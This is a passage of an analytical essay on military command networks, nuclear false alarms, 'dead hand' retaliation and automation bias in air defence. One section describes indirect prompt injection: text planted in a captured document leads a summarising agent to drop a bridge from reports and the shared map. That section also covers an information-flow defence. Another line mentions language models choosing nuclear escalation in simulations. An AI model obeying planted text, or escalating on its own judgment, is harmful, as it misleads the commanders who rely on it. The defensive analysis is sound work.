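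The Army uses a common data layer so that two divisions fighting side by side can exchange data, and so that a new sensor or weapon needs only one connection. Divisions can still choose different applications and switch between satellite, private 5G and ground radio links, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). But a serious flaw in the data layer would now affect both divisions, and eventually many more. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

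The expansion has begun. On 30 September 2026, Anduril won a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years. Nine other companies will build applications on the same foundation (Military Times, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026). The Army's III Armored Corps is getting the communications and computing layers first, while I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, is to get all four layers (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026).

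### Software agents and hostile text

Agents make a shared network easier to exploit because they act on what they read. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An opponent can therefore hide an instruction in a document or message that the agent will later read, a technique security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

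The harm a planted instruction does depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose an agent summarises captured documents, and one contains an instruction to omit a certain bridge. If the agent obeys, an officer gets a misleading summary. If the agent can also change the shared map, the bridge may disappear from every tablet in the division. If it passes its summary to a second agent that plans routes, the second agent receives the opponent's text as a report from its own side.

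Agent Network, the Pentagon's set of targeting agents, continuously scans intelligence feeds, some of which must contain material that the enemy wrote or could influence. A person still decides on each strike, but may not know that hostile text has shaped the options. The number of agents is also a problem. A defence intelligence security official not directly involved in the programme told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*) that staff were building their own agents, and that keeping track of how each one performs was a major challenge.

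Army Cyber Command is moving more carefully. It has planned a network-defence team of AI agents, which its people train in an isolated test area and then supervise on part of the real network. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that so far none of the agents had strayed and that the restrictions on them would loosen in steps. Their clean record under tight restrictions is encouraging but weak evidence of how they would behave with more freedom.

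A separate Army project, Griffin, is meant to let agents respond to attacks before a human operator can. The Army's existing monitoring software detects malicious activity about 90% of the time, one official said. No false-alarm rate was reported, but it matters just as much once agents can act, because an agent that can cut off a suspicious application can also cut off a healthy one. An opponent could try to provoke that mistake during a battle.

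#### A defence that tracks where data came from

One way to limit hostile text is to label every piece of data and restrict what an agent may do after reading it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built an agent called Prudentia on this principle, which computer scientists call information-flow control. It works roughly like this:

1. The system labels each item as trusted or untrusted. A user's request is trusted, and an email from outside is not.
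2. Anything derived from an untrusted item is also untrusted, even if the agent mixes it with trusted material.
3. Untrusted text stays in a sealed container. The planning model can pass the container to another program without reading what is inside.
4. If the planning model opens the container, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted.
5. Before any consequential action, such as sending a payment, a fixed rule checks the label. If the decision rests on untrusted material, the system blocks it or asks a person.

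The check in the last step is ordinary code, so persuasive wording can't change its result. The labels can also record who may read each item. If A, B and C may read one report, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. A rule like this would address the open access that Chiulli criticised.

Older versions of this defence blocked so many legitimate actions that agents completed up to 30% fewer tasks on a standard benchmark. Prudentia reduces the need for approval by taking the rules into account when it plans. It can also let a person endorse a document once instead of approving each resulting action, so an email containing ten tasks needs one approval rather than ten.

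On the benchmark, which covers banking, messaging, travel and office work, Prudentia reduced human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with the earlier system it builds on. At most, that would cut 190 approvals to 100. With no human help, it completed up to 9% more tasks. It needed no approvals on a second benchmark, where the agent never had to base its plan on untrusted text. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals under harmless conditions and assumed that a person would grant them.

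I doubt that the saving would be as large in a targeting cell. Almost everything there depends on untrusted material, because the enemy can influence sensors, intercepts and informants. Either a person would still have to approve most consequential actions, or the staff would have to endorse whole feeds. Endorsing a feed is risky, because one mistaken endorsement would clear every action that relies on it.

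The guarantee holds only if the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so it does not protect against an intruder with an officer's password or a supplier who tampers with a tool. It can stop the agent from treating text in a captured document as orders, but if an officer endorses a false report of tanks in a village, the system will treat that report as trusted. The guarantee would still be worth having, because it lets reviewers focus on the decisions that hostile text could have affected.

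### Suppliers and updates

An update system gives an opponent a short route into every unit. Computers normally install only updates that carry the supplier's digital signature, a code that nobody can produce without a secret key. This stops outsiders from forging an update, but not someone who has broken into the supplier.

SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, disclosed in December 2020 that intruders had hidden malicious code in its updates, which up to 18,000 customers had installed. The US government blamed Russian intelligence. Updates can also do damage by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

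A channel used to manage equipment remotely carries a similar risk. As Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers got into the management network of a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. They sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in customers' modems. Viasat said the attack knocked out tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The attackers didn't need to break into each modem, because every modem accepted commands from that network.

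A force has to keep updating its software to repair known flaws, but it can send the updates out in batches. If a tenth of the units get an update each day, a fault that appears immediately will reach only the first tenth. But the average unit then waits 4.5 days for a repair, and an opponent can study the first batch to learn what the flaw was. Batches also don't protect against malicious code that stays dormant until a chosen date.

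Checking suppliers before buying also helps. DoW OIG (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general, reports an agreement to have contracting officers verify that contractors find and fix vulnerabilities. Some parts of the department scan products before buying or using them, which the inspector general describes as good practice. Software can do a growing share of this work. Ghanem reports that in a 2025 DARPA competition that barred human help, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 real ones that were previously unknown. But they missed the other nine planted flaws, and on a common platform one missed flaw reaches every unit. An AI model is also more likely to miss mistakes in code that it wrote itself.

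### Central and distributed control

People often propose distributed control as the answer to all this. It helps, but distributing the computers is different from distributing the software:

| Design | What an opponent must compromise to stop the whole force | What the force can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One central server | The server or the links to it | Follow its last orders until staff restore the server |
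| Many local computers with the same software | One shared flaw or the update system | Very little until a repair arrives |
| Many local computers with different software | Several unrelated flaws | Carry on with the unaffected units, though they may exchange less data |

NGC2 is closest to the second design. GAO describes an infrastructure layer that works with or without a connection to distant data centres, and the new equipment includes servers that process data close to the front. This makes the system harder to disable with missiles or jamming. If a division has ten command posts and the enemy destroys one, the other nine can keep working. But an opponent who exploits a flaw in the common data layer might disable all ten.

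The staff of a central system have only one place to watch, and they can correct a false report once for everybody. In a distributed network, by contrast, an enemy with a captured tablet may be able to feed false positions into the shared map, and units that have lost contact will keep acting on the old version. The network could require two separate posts to confirm a target before an attack, which has the same trade-off as requiring two sensors to agree.

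The third design is the most robust against a single flaw, but also the most expensive. A cheaper compromise is to use the common platform every day and keep a small, different system in case it fails, such as voice radio, paper maps and officers who know the purpose of their orders. The backup couldn't handle the traffic from 2,500 devices, but a few companies could use it to keep fighting. Soldiers would have to keep the maps current and practise using them, which would take up some of the time the software is supposed to save them.

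## Nuclear warning: false alarms and automatic retaliation

Nuclear warning networks were among the first military systems in which one fault could send the same error to several headquarters. In this setting, a wrongful engagement would be a nuclear launch against a country that had not attacked, and a missed engagement would be a failure to retaliate, perhaps because a surprise strike had killed the leaders who could order it. An enemy who expected that failure might be more willing to strike.

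By 1980 the United States watched for missiles with satellites, which detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars, which then tracked the missile itself. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators, describe how the data travelled. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado, analysed it and sent the results to three other posts: the Pentagon's command centre, that centre's backup, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Satellites and one type of radar also reported directly to all four posts. A missile launched from Soviet territory took about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less.

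An alarm could lead to up to three conference calls. In the first, a missile display conference, duty officers compared their data. The second, a threat assessment conference, added senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only the third, a missile attack conference, brought in the president, as a February 1977 White House table released by the National Security Archive also shows. Nobody had convened a missile attack conference by October 1980.

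### November 1979: test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack of about 1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that it resembled a real all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The same attack appeared on screens at SAC and the Pentagon, which made a local glitch seem unlikely. But all three were showing the same test software, which had somehow reached NORAD's live display.

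Officers checked the display against the sensors. In a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the satellites were working normally and had seen no launches. The radars had detected no submarine missiles, although the display showed more than 200. SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds, and the conference participants judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation gives the time as eight minutes.

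The alarm reached a threat assessment conference, one level below the president. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* also reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved, so his account probably deserves more weight, though he also had a reason to reassure the president.

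NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

### June 1980: a 46-cent chip

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter, describes a false alarm on 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first false display, 2,020 more missiles appeared. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and soon afterwards 220 long-range missiles that had supposedly already landed.

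NORAD's own screen showed nothing, because its data took a different route. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip in the computer that assembled these messages randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, and NORAD had no display of the outgoing messages.

Hart and Goldwater list three reasons the officers concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not fit any pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

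Even so, officers carried out some of the response by following preset rules, much as a program would. SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but such a conference was also the signal for Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that no attack was under way. The Joint Chiefs later issued procedures for confirming a warning before anyone moved forces, according to a Pacific Command history released by the National Security Archive.

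NORAD also installed an automatic block to stop the false messages, but the block failed on 6 June, when the fault returned while engineers were trying to reproduce it. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD rejected the warning almost at once, and SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false display.

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing a nuclear war during the false alarms. GAO testified in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true, because starting a bomber's engines is many steps short of sending it to attack.

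The president may have been closer to hearing of an attack than the conference calls suggest. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that an aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, which fits Gates's explanation that exercise tapes were to blame. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The numbers fit June better, because SAC's display that day showed 200 missiles and then 2,020 more, or 2,220 in all. The story relies on what Brzezinski told Gates, and Brzezinski had assumed that he would wait for confirmation before waking the president.

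### September 1983: Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier (National Park Service, *Stanislav Petrov*). The computer reported an American missile, then more, five in all (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*).

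Petrov had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real American attack, and no radar had confirmed these five. The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than in the American cases, because radar cannot detect a missile that is still below the horizon. He had only minutes and couldn't be sure, but he telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellites misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

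Petrov could not have launched anything, and his silence would not have stopped the warning, because the computer sent it up the chain of command automatically. *Stanislav Petrov*, a biographical article, gives two views of what might have followed. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought that leaders would have retaliated if they were told an attack was coming and had a couple of minutes to decide. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, points out that at least three more command levels would have assessed the alarm.

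Soviet planning also supports Podvig's view. The Soviet Union had organised its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived, and in the early 1980s it was only starting to prepare to launch while under attack. If every level of command had believed the satellite warning, the General Staff would probably have done no more than issue a preliminary command to ready the missiles, then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

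That makes it unlikely that Petrov's report alone prevented a launch. Blair's worry is still somewhat reasonable, because frightened leaders can depart from a plan, and a preliminary command could have alarmed the Americans if they had detected it. Petrov didn't know what his superiors would do either, and it took some courage to contradict a system whose designers were proud that a computer made the assessment.

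### Why doubt was reasonable

A warning can come from a good sensor and still probably be false, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that the chance of an attack in a given hour is 1 in a million, the sensor detects 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 hours without one. Then:

chance of attack after a warning = (attack chance × detection rate) / (attack chance × detection rate + no-attack chance × false-alarm rate)

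The numerator is 0.99 in a million, and false alarms add about 100 in a million to the denominator. The probability that an alarm signals a real attack is therefore 0.99/100.99, or about 1%. At these rates, the sensor would raise a false alarm roughly every 14 months, while a real attack would come about once in 114 years.

Now add an independent second sensor that detects 99% of attacks and wrongly reports one 1% of the time. If it also reports an attack, the chance rises to about 50%. If it stays silent, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. The table also shows what happens in a crisis, when the chance of attack in an hour might be 1 in 1,000:

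| Evidence (illustrative) | Chance of attack, quiet times | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One warning | about 1% | about 91% |
| One warning, second sensor agrees | about 50% | about 99.9% |
| One warning, second sensor silent | about 0.01% | about 9% |

When tensions are low, an officer who dismissed a warning from a single sensor would nearly always be right. Dismissing one in a crisis would be dangerous, but if a second sensor detects nothing, the chance of a real attack is 9%, so a launch would have a 91% chance of hitting a country that had not attacked. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have had worse outcomes if they had occurred during Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

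If anything, the invented false-alarm rate is too low, which favors automation. Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences from the start of 1979 to early October 1980. One followed a real Soviet training launch and the other three were errors, which works out to about one error every 5,000 hours. At that rate, a warning in quiet times would imply only a 0.5% chance of attack. At a lower level, duty officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America in 18 months, roughly one every four days.

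The three identical displays of November 1979 counted as only one warning because NORAD had supplied all of them. Even a high-confidence report from one sensor needs confirmation from a second. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three West Coast radars had reported "with high confidence" in October 1979 that a submarine had launched a missile. The radar had actually detected a falling rocket body.

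Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, later wondered what to do with "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). An approaching missile can take several minutes to come within range of the radars that would confirm a satellite's warning. Faster software can shorten the discussion of the evidence, but not this delay.

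### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter in the 1980s, because it feared that an American strike on its leaders and command centres would prevent retaliation. It's an extreme response to the vulnerability of headquarters. The National Security Archive's 2012 account, which draws on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, describes how it would have worked:

1. The system checks for certain conditions, reportedly including nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and a loss of contact with political and military leaders.
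2. If those conditions hold, a small crew in a deep bunker can launch special command rockets.
3. The rockets transmit launch orders to the nuclear missiles in their silos as they fly.

According to some accounts, the leadership would first have had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. Most accounts include a human crew, so the system was probably not the fully automatic "doomsday machine" described in popular articles. But Blair was uneasy that it gave launch orders to a few people "with so much automation".

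Perimeter could have made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who expects to die in the first strike has to decide whether to launch on a warning that may be false. If retaliation will happen anyway, the leader can wait. A false alarm from a satellite fooled by sunlight also could not have met Perimeter's launch conditions, which included nuclear explosions.

The risk shifts to cases where the conditions are met without an attack. A nuclear accident near a command centre, for example, could cause both an explosion and a loss of contact, so the two signals are not fully independent. The crew would be a useful check if they could learn about the accident from someone outside. If they saw only the system's own indicators, they would add little except the chance that they might wait or refuse.

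It is still uncertain how Perimeter's sensors worked, how much discretion the crew had and whether they could have cancelled an order. Only Russian records could settle most of these questions. The National Security Archive says that Perimeter may have operated as late as the early 1990s, and a Russian missile commander said in 2011 that it was still on duty. The secrecy is odd if Perimeter was meant to deter, because an enemy can't be deterred by a system it doesn't know about, but a secret system could still reassure its owners.

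### Proposals for an American version

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, proposed that the United States consider using AI to automate nuclear retaliation. They argued that Russian and Chinese modernisation was shrinking the time American leaders would have to detect an attack, decide and send orders. The threats they cited included hypersonic missiles and stealthy nuclear cruise missiles, which might arrive with little warning. The system would detect an attack and direct the response using decisions the president had made before the crisis.

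They describe a real problem. An airborne command post doesn't help if it can't take off in time, and a president who has three minutes and a confusing briefing may not exercise much judgement. Five years later, in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (War on the Rocks), they wrote that nobody knows whether the existing system would let a president decide accurately in time. They also pointed to China's nuclear expansion, Russia's threats and North Korea's growing arsenal.

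Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, noted the similarity to the Soviet system, and O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that an American dead hand should "remain a dead issue". The proposal is most open to objection where it goes beyond Perimeter. In their later article, Lowther and McGiffin worry about the minutes after either a launch detection or a nuclear detonation. A detonation is strong evidence of an attack, but a launch detection may be another case of the 1% in the table, and a machine that acted on it immediately would save time only by not waiting for the second sensor to check it.

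Speed also matters less to a country whose missile submarines can survive a first strike and retaliate hours later. The submarines still need an order, so an attack on the leadership remains a threat. The United States can reduce that threat by dispersing successors and command posts, or by authorising certain officers in advance to act if the president is dead. Advance authority risks an unauthorised launch, but those officers could look for evidence that the designers of an automatic system had not thought of.

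Developers would also struggle to train such a system, because nobody has data from a real nuclear exchange. They would have to rely on exercises and simulations, and in November 1979 simulated data looked like a real attack. Language models have sometimes chosen nuclear escalation in simulated crises.

Four decades ago, Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the officers who judge whether an attack is happening separate from those who respond to it. The people they questioned agreed, although there had been little formal study. The recommendation supports another objection to automatic retaliation, because a single program that did both jobs would remove this separation, and an error in its assessment would lead directly to an order to respond.

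### Commitments to human control

Most of the nuclear powers that have spoken publicly about automating nuclear command have promised to keep people in charge. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress stated as policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

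In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, over the opposition of the United States and Russia. The American and Chinese affirmation isn't a treaty, and Russia, which owns Perimeter, was not part of it. A president can also change American policy fairly quickly, as the June 2026 order to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons illustrates.

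The American wording is stronger than a promise that a person will press the button, because it also covers actions that inform the decision. But it doesn't specify how much of that information may be filtered by software. Suppose a program combines the satellite and radar data and tells the president only that an attack is "94% likely". The president would still decide, but he couldn't compare the two sources, and that comparison is what showed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 to be false.

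### What the surviving records leave out

The clean record is less impressive than it looks, because if officers had badly mishandled one of these alarms, the memoranda and many of their readers might not exist. There were 147 conferences on possible threats in 1979 and the first half of 1980. If each had carried a 1% chance of ending in an accidental war, there would still have been a 23% chance of getting through all of them (0.99¹⁴⁷). And if such a war would have destroyed the records, anyone able to read them would find no accidental war, whatever the true risk was.

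That is an extreme version, since a mistaken launch might leave many survivors and archives. Smaller failures are also visible, such as the command aircraft that took off after the all-clear. They are probably better evidence of how the system performs under stress than the absence of war is. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* attributed the system's shortcomings to poor management and inadequate computers. Good decisions by duty officers could easily have hidden those shortcomings.

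The records can also overstate people's advantage over machines. NORAD kept no count of false messages from its computers and communications before June 1980, so nobody can compare the rates at which software and officers caught errors. In both American cases, the officers were right largely because they trusted the satellites and radars that had detected nothing. A program that required those sensors to confirm an attack would also have rejected both alarms. The officers' advantage was that they could check the warnings against the sensors without anyone having foreseen the fault, whereas the automatic block NORAD wrote for a known fault failed within three days.

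No attack was under way in any of these false alarms, so an officer who always judged that there was no attack would have been right every time. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same crews could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. The cases are therefore fairly good evidence that people can prevent a wrongful nuclear launch in peacetime, but they provide almost no evidence of how often people would miss a real attack.

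## Human supervisors of fast systems: when they catch errors and when they do not

The American officers who rejected the false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980 could check each warning against sensors that had detected nothing. A soldier who supervises an air-defence battery, or approves targets from a list, may have little besides the machine's own display and only seconds to study it. How much protection this person provides depends on how many of the machine's errors he or she catches:

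remaining error = machine error × (1 − share the person catches)

Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 attacks and 30 of them are wrong. If the supervisor catches 80% of these errors, 6 wrongful attacks go ahead. If haste or fatigue cuts the catch rate to 10%, 27 go ahead, even though a person still approves every attack.

A more accurate machine can leave more errors uncorrected if it makes its supervisor less alert. If the machine errs 1% of the time and the supervisor catches 10% of its errors, the remaining error rate is 0.9%, compared with 0.6% for the less accurate machine with an alert supervisor. There is some evidence that people do become less alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that automation bias caused significantly more errors when an aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

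The share of errors a supervisor catches means little without the share of correct attacks they wrongly block. A supervisor who rejects one proposed attack in ten at random catches 10% of the errors, but also blocks 10% of the correct attacks.

### What sets the catch rate

Supervisors need time to catch errors. Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot turned robotics professor, writes in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that even a perfectly attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react. That delay matters mainly against fast threats, such as incoming rockets. Identifying an object takes much longer, and Cummings cites research showing that people under time pressure tend to leave out relevant information.

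Supervisors also need information that doesn't share the machine's mistakes, and such information can be hard to recognise in combat. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, but they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos recalls that every input pointed the same way. The inputs were probably less independent than they seemed, because soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is near are more likely to take distant movement for the enemy.

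Supervisors get little practice at catching errors when errors are rare. Someone who reviews 20 proposals a day from a machine that errs once in 1,000 will encounter an error about every 50 days. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Army's Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operators who seldom control a system by hand are slower to notice a fault and take longer to regain control. He says simulators help only partly, because it is hard to train for the extreme situations in which a supervisor has to step in.

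Supervisors catch a smaller share of errors when they have too much or too little work. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Crews stop paying attention when the sky is empty, and they can't study every track during a mass raid.

A supervisor who spots an error must also have the authority to refuse the proposal. An army can weaken that authority without a formal order, for example by judging its crews on speed. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that when approvers have no reasonable chance to check a proposal, or to act on what they find, the organisation is misusing the system and the approvers are not showing automation bias. The distinction matters in practice because training may make people more alert but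 won't give them more time.

### Patriot in 2003

An engineer told Hawley that the manufacturer had adapted the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile. Patriot covers lower airspace, where friendly aircraft are common and the computer can more easily misidentify a track. When Patriot was fielded in 1984, the Army's guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

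That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through every step of an engagement. Patriot's apparent success then persuaded the Army to rely on automatic mode. Hawley set out his objections in an unpublished 1992 paper on how people supervise automated air defence, but he says he failed to persuade the people developing the system and its training.

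Of the 11 engagements US Patriot units carried out during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). The two mistakes make up 18% of the engagements, though with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The 18% is a share of all engagements, not of the friendly aircraft Patriot detected.

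The first victim was a British Tornado. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed they were defending themselves. Earlier tests had shown that the system could make this kind of mistake, but operator training did not cover it. Crews practised fixed drills in a culture that emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

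Accounts differ on how much the operators did. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* describes the batteries as in automatic mode when the Tornado was shot down, so they would fire unless someone intervened. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack. If so, requiring approval did not prevent the error, because the person trusted the system's wrong label.

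After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley describes how the second shootdown happened under this new rule:

1. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant that the crews should prepare to fire.
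3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
4. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker. It found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

The new rule gave a person control over the launch, but the director did not realise that his order would cause a launch. Either he didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode, or he forgot under pressure what that meant. A separate command for "prepare" would have helped more than telling him to be vigilant. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for failing to abort the missile in flight, which Hawley considered unfair and a clear case of hindsight bias.

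The Air Force then required Patriot units to get specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that, and Hawley writes that the change effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction caused no missed engagements, but in a different week it might have caused several.

In 2004 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended moving Patriot towards a "man-in-the-loop" approach and training crews on confusing scenarios with surprises. The Army added oversight and taught operators to question the computer's labels. But in 2017 Hawley reported that training was not much longer, that soldiers still left operator jobs before becoming proficient, and that similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script.

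### Aegis and the Navy's approach

Aegis has an automatic mode too, but the Navy has relied more on its crews. Comparing the two services, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, while several qualified sailors help identify the track in an Aegis engagement. Aegis crews can also automate individual identification tasks, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing.

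A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the equipment used to request identification from aircraft might be faulty. It told them to get as many aircraft as possible to the contact, but to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct reply did not come. So even a crew that distrusted the equipment could target a friendly jet with a broken transponder when there was no time to check.

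The USS *Vincennes*'s 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner shows that a crew can err even when its data is largely correct. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the ship's Aegis system identified the plane as civilian and showed it climbing. The crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier.

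In their later paper, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat the case as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. That would require the crew to have noticed the correct information and rejected it, but according to the earlier account they did not seem to recognise it, which fits overload better. In either case, the human check made the system worse, because people replaced a correct identification with a wrong one. Aegis would not necessarily have been safer if it had fired automatically, since that would have depended on the rules the crew had set.

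On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The jet was returning from a strike on Houthi targets in Yemen when the ship mistook it for an incoming missile and launched two interceptors, according to The Washington Times (2025). The ship narrowly missed a second F/A-18, and nobody died. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but that commanders saw what was happening too late to use it.

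The Navy's investigation found three contributing problems: the cruiser had too few chances to train with the rest of its carrier group, the group lacked cohesion, and there was too little "forceful backup" on the ship, the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). Air Force Times also reported rushed training and failed equipment. Officials stressed that this accident and three later mishaps on the same deployment were preventable, despite the pressure of operations (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025).

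These findings help explain why several sailors may add less protection than their number suggests. If they all rely on the same information and follow the first identification, or doubt it but won't contradict a superior, the crew has roughly one check. Joint training could have helped with both problems, because sailors who regularly work with the carrier's pilots are more likely to know when jets are due back and whom to call.

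These accidents can't show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach was safer. Ships and land batteries encounter different traffic, and a fair comparison would also need the number of friendly aircraft that each service's crews correctly left alone.

### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can measure catch rates more directly, because the researchers know when the machine is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 study by Kathleen Mosier and others in which pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist told them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Of the pilots using the automated checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional one.

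A pilot could make this mistake in two ways, which Jovchevski and colleagues call weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, the pilot never looks at the contradictory evidence. In the strong form, the pilot sees it and follows the machine anyway. A clearer display might help a pilot who overlooked the fire indicator, but not one who saw it and trusted the computer over it. Neither fits the Patriot director's mistake, because he did not mean to fire.

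Experience does not reliably protect people from relying too much on automation. In a later study by Mosier's team, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem because the automation had not alerted them. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which wrong computer advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

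#### Nine countries and West Point

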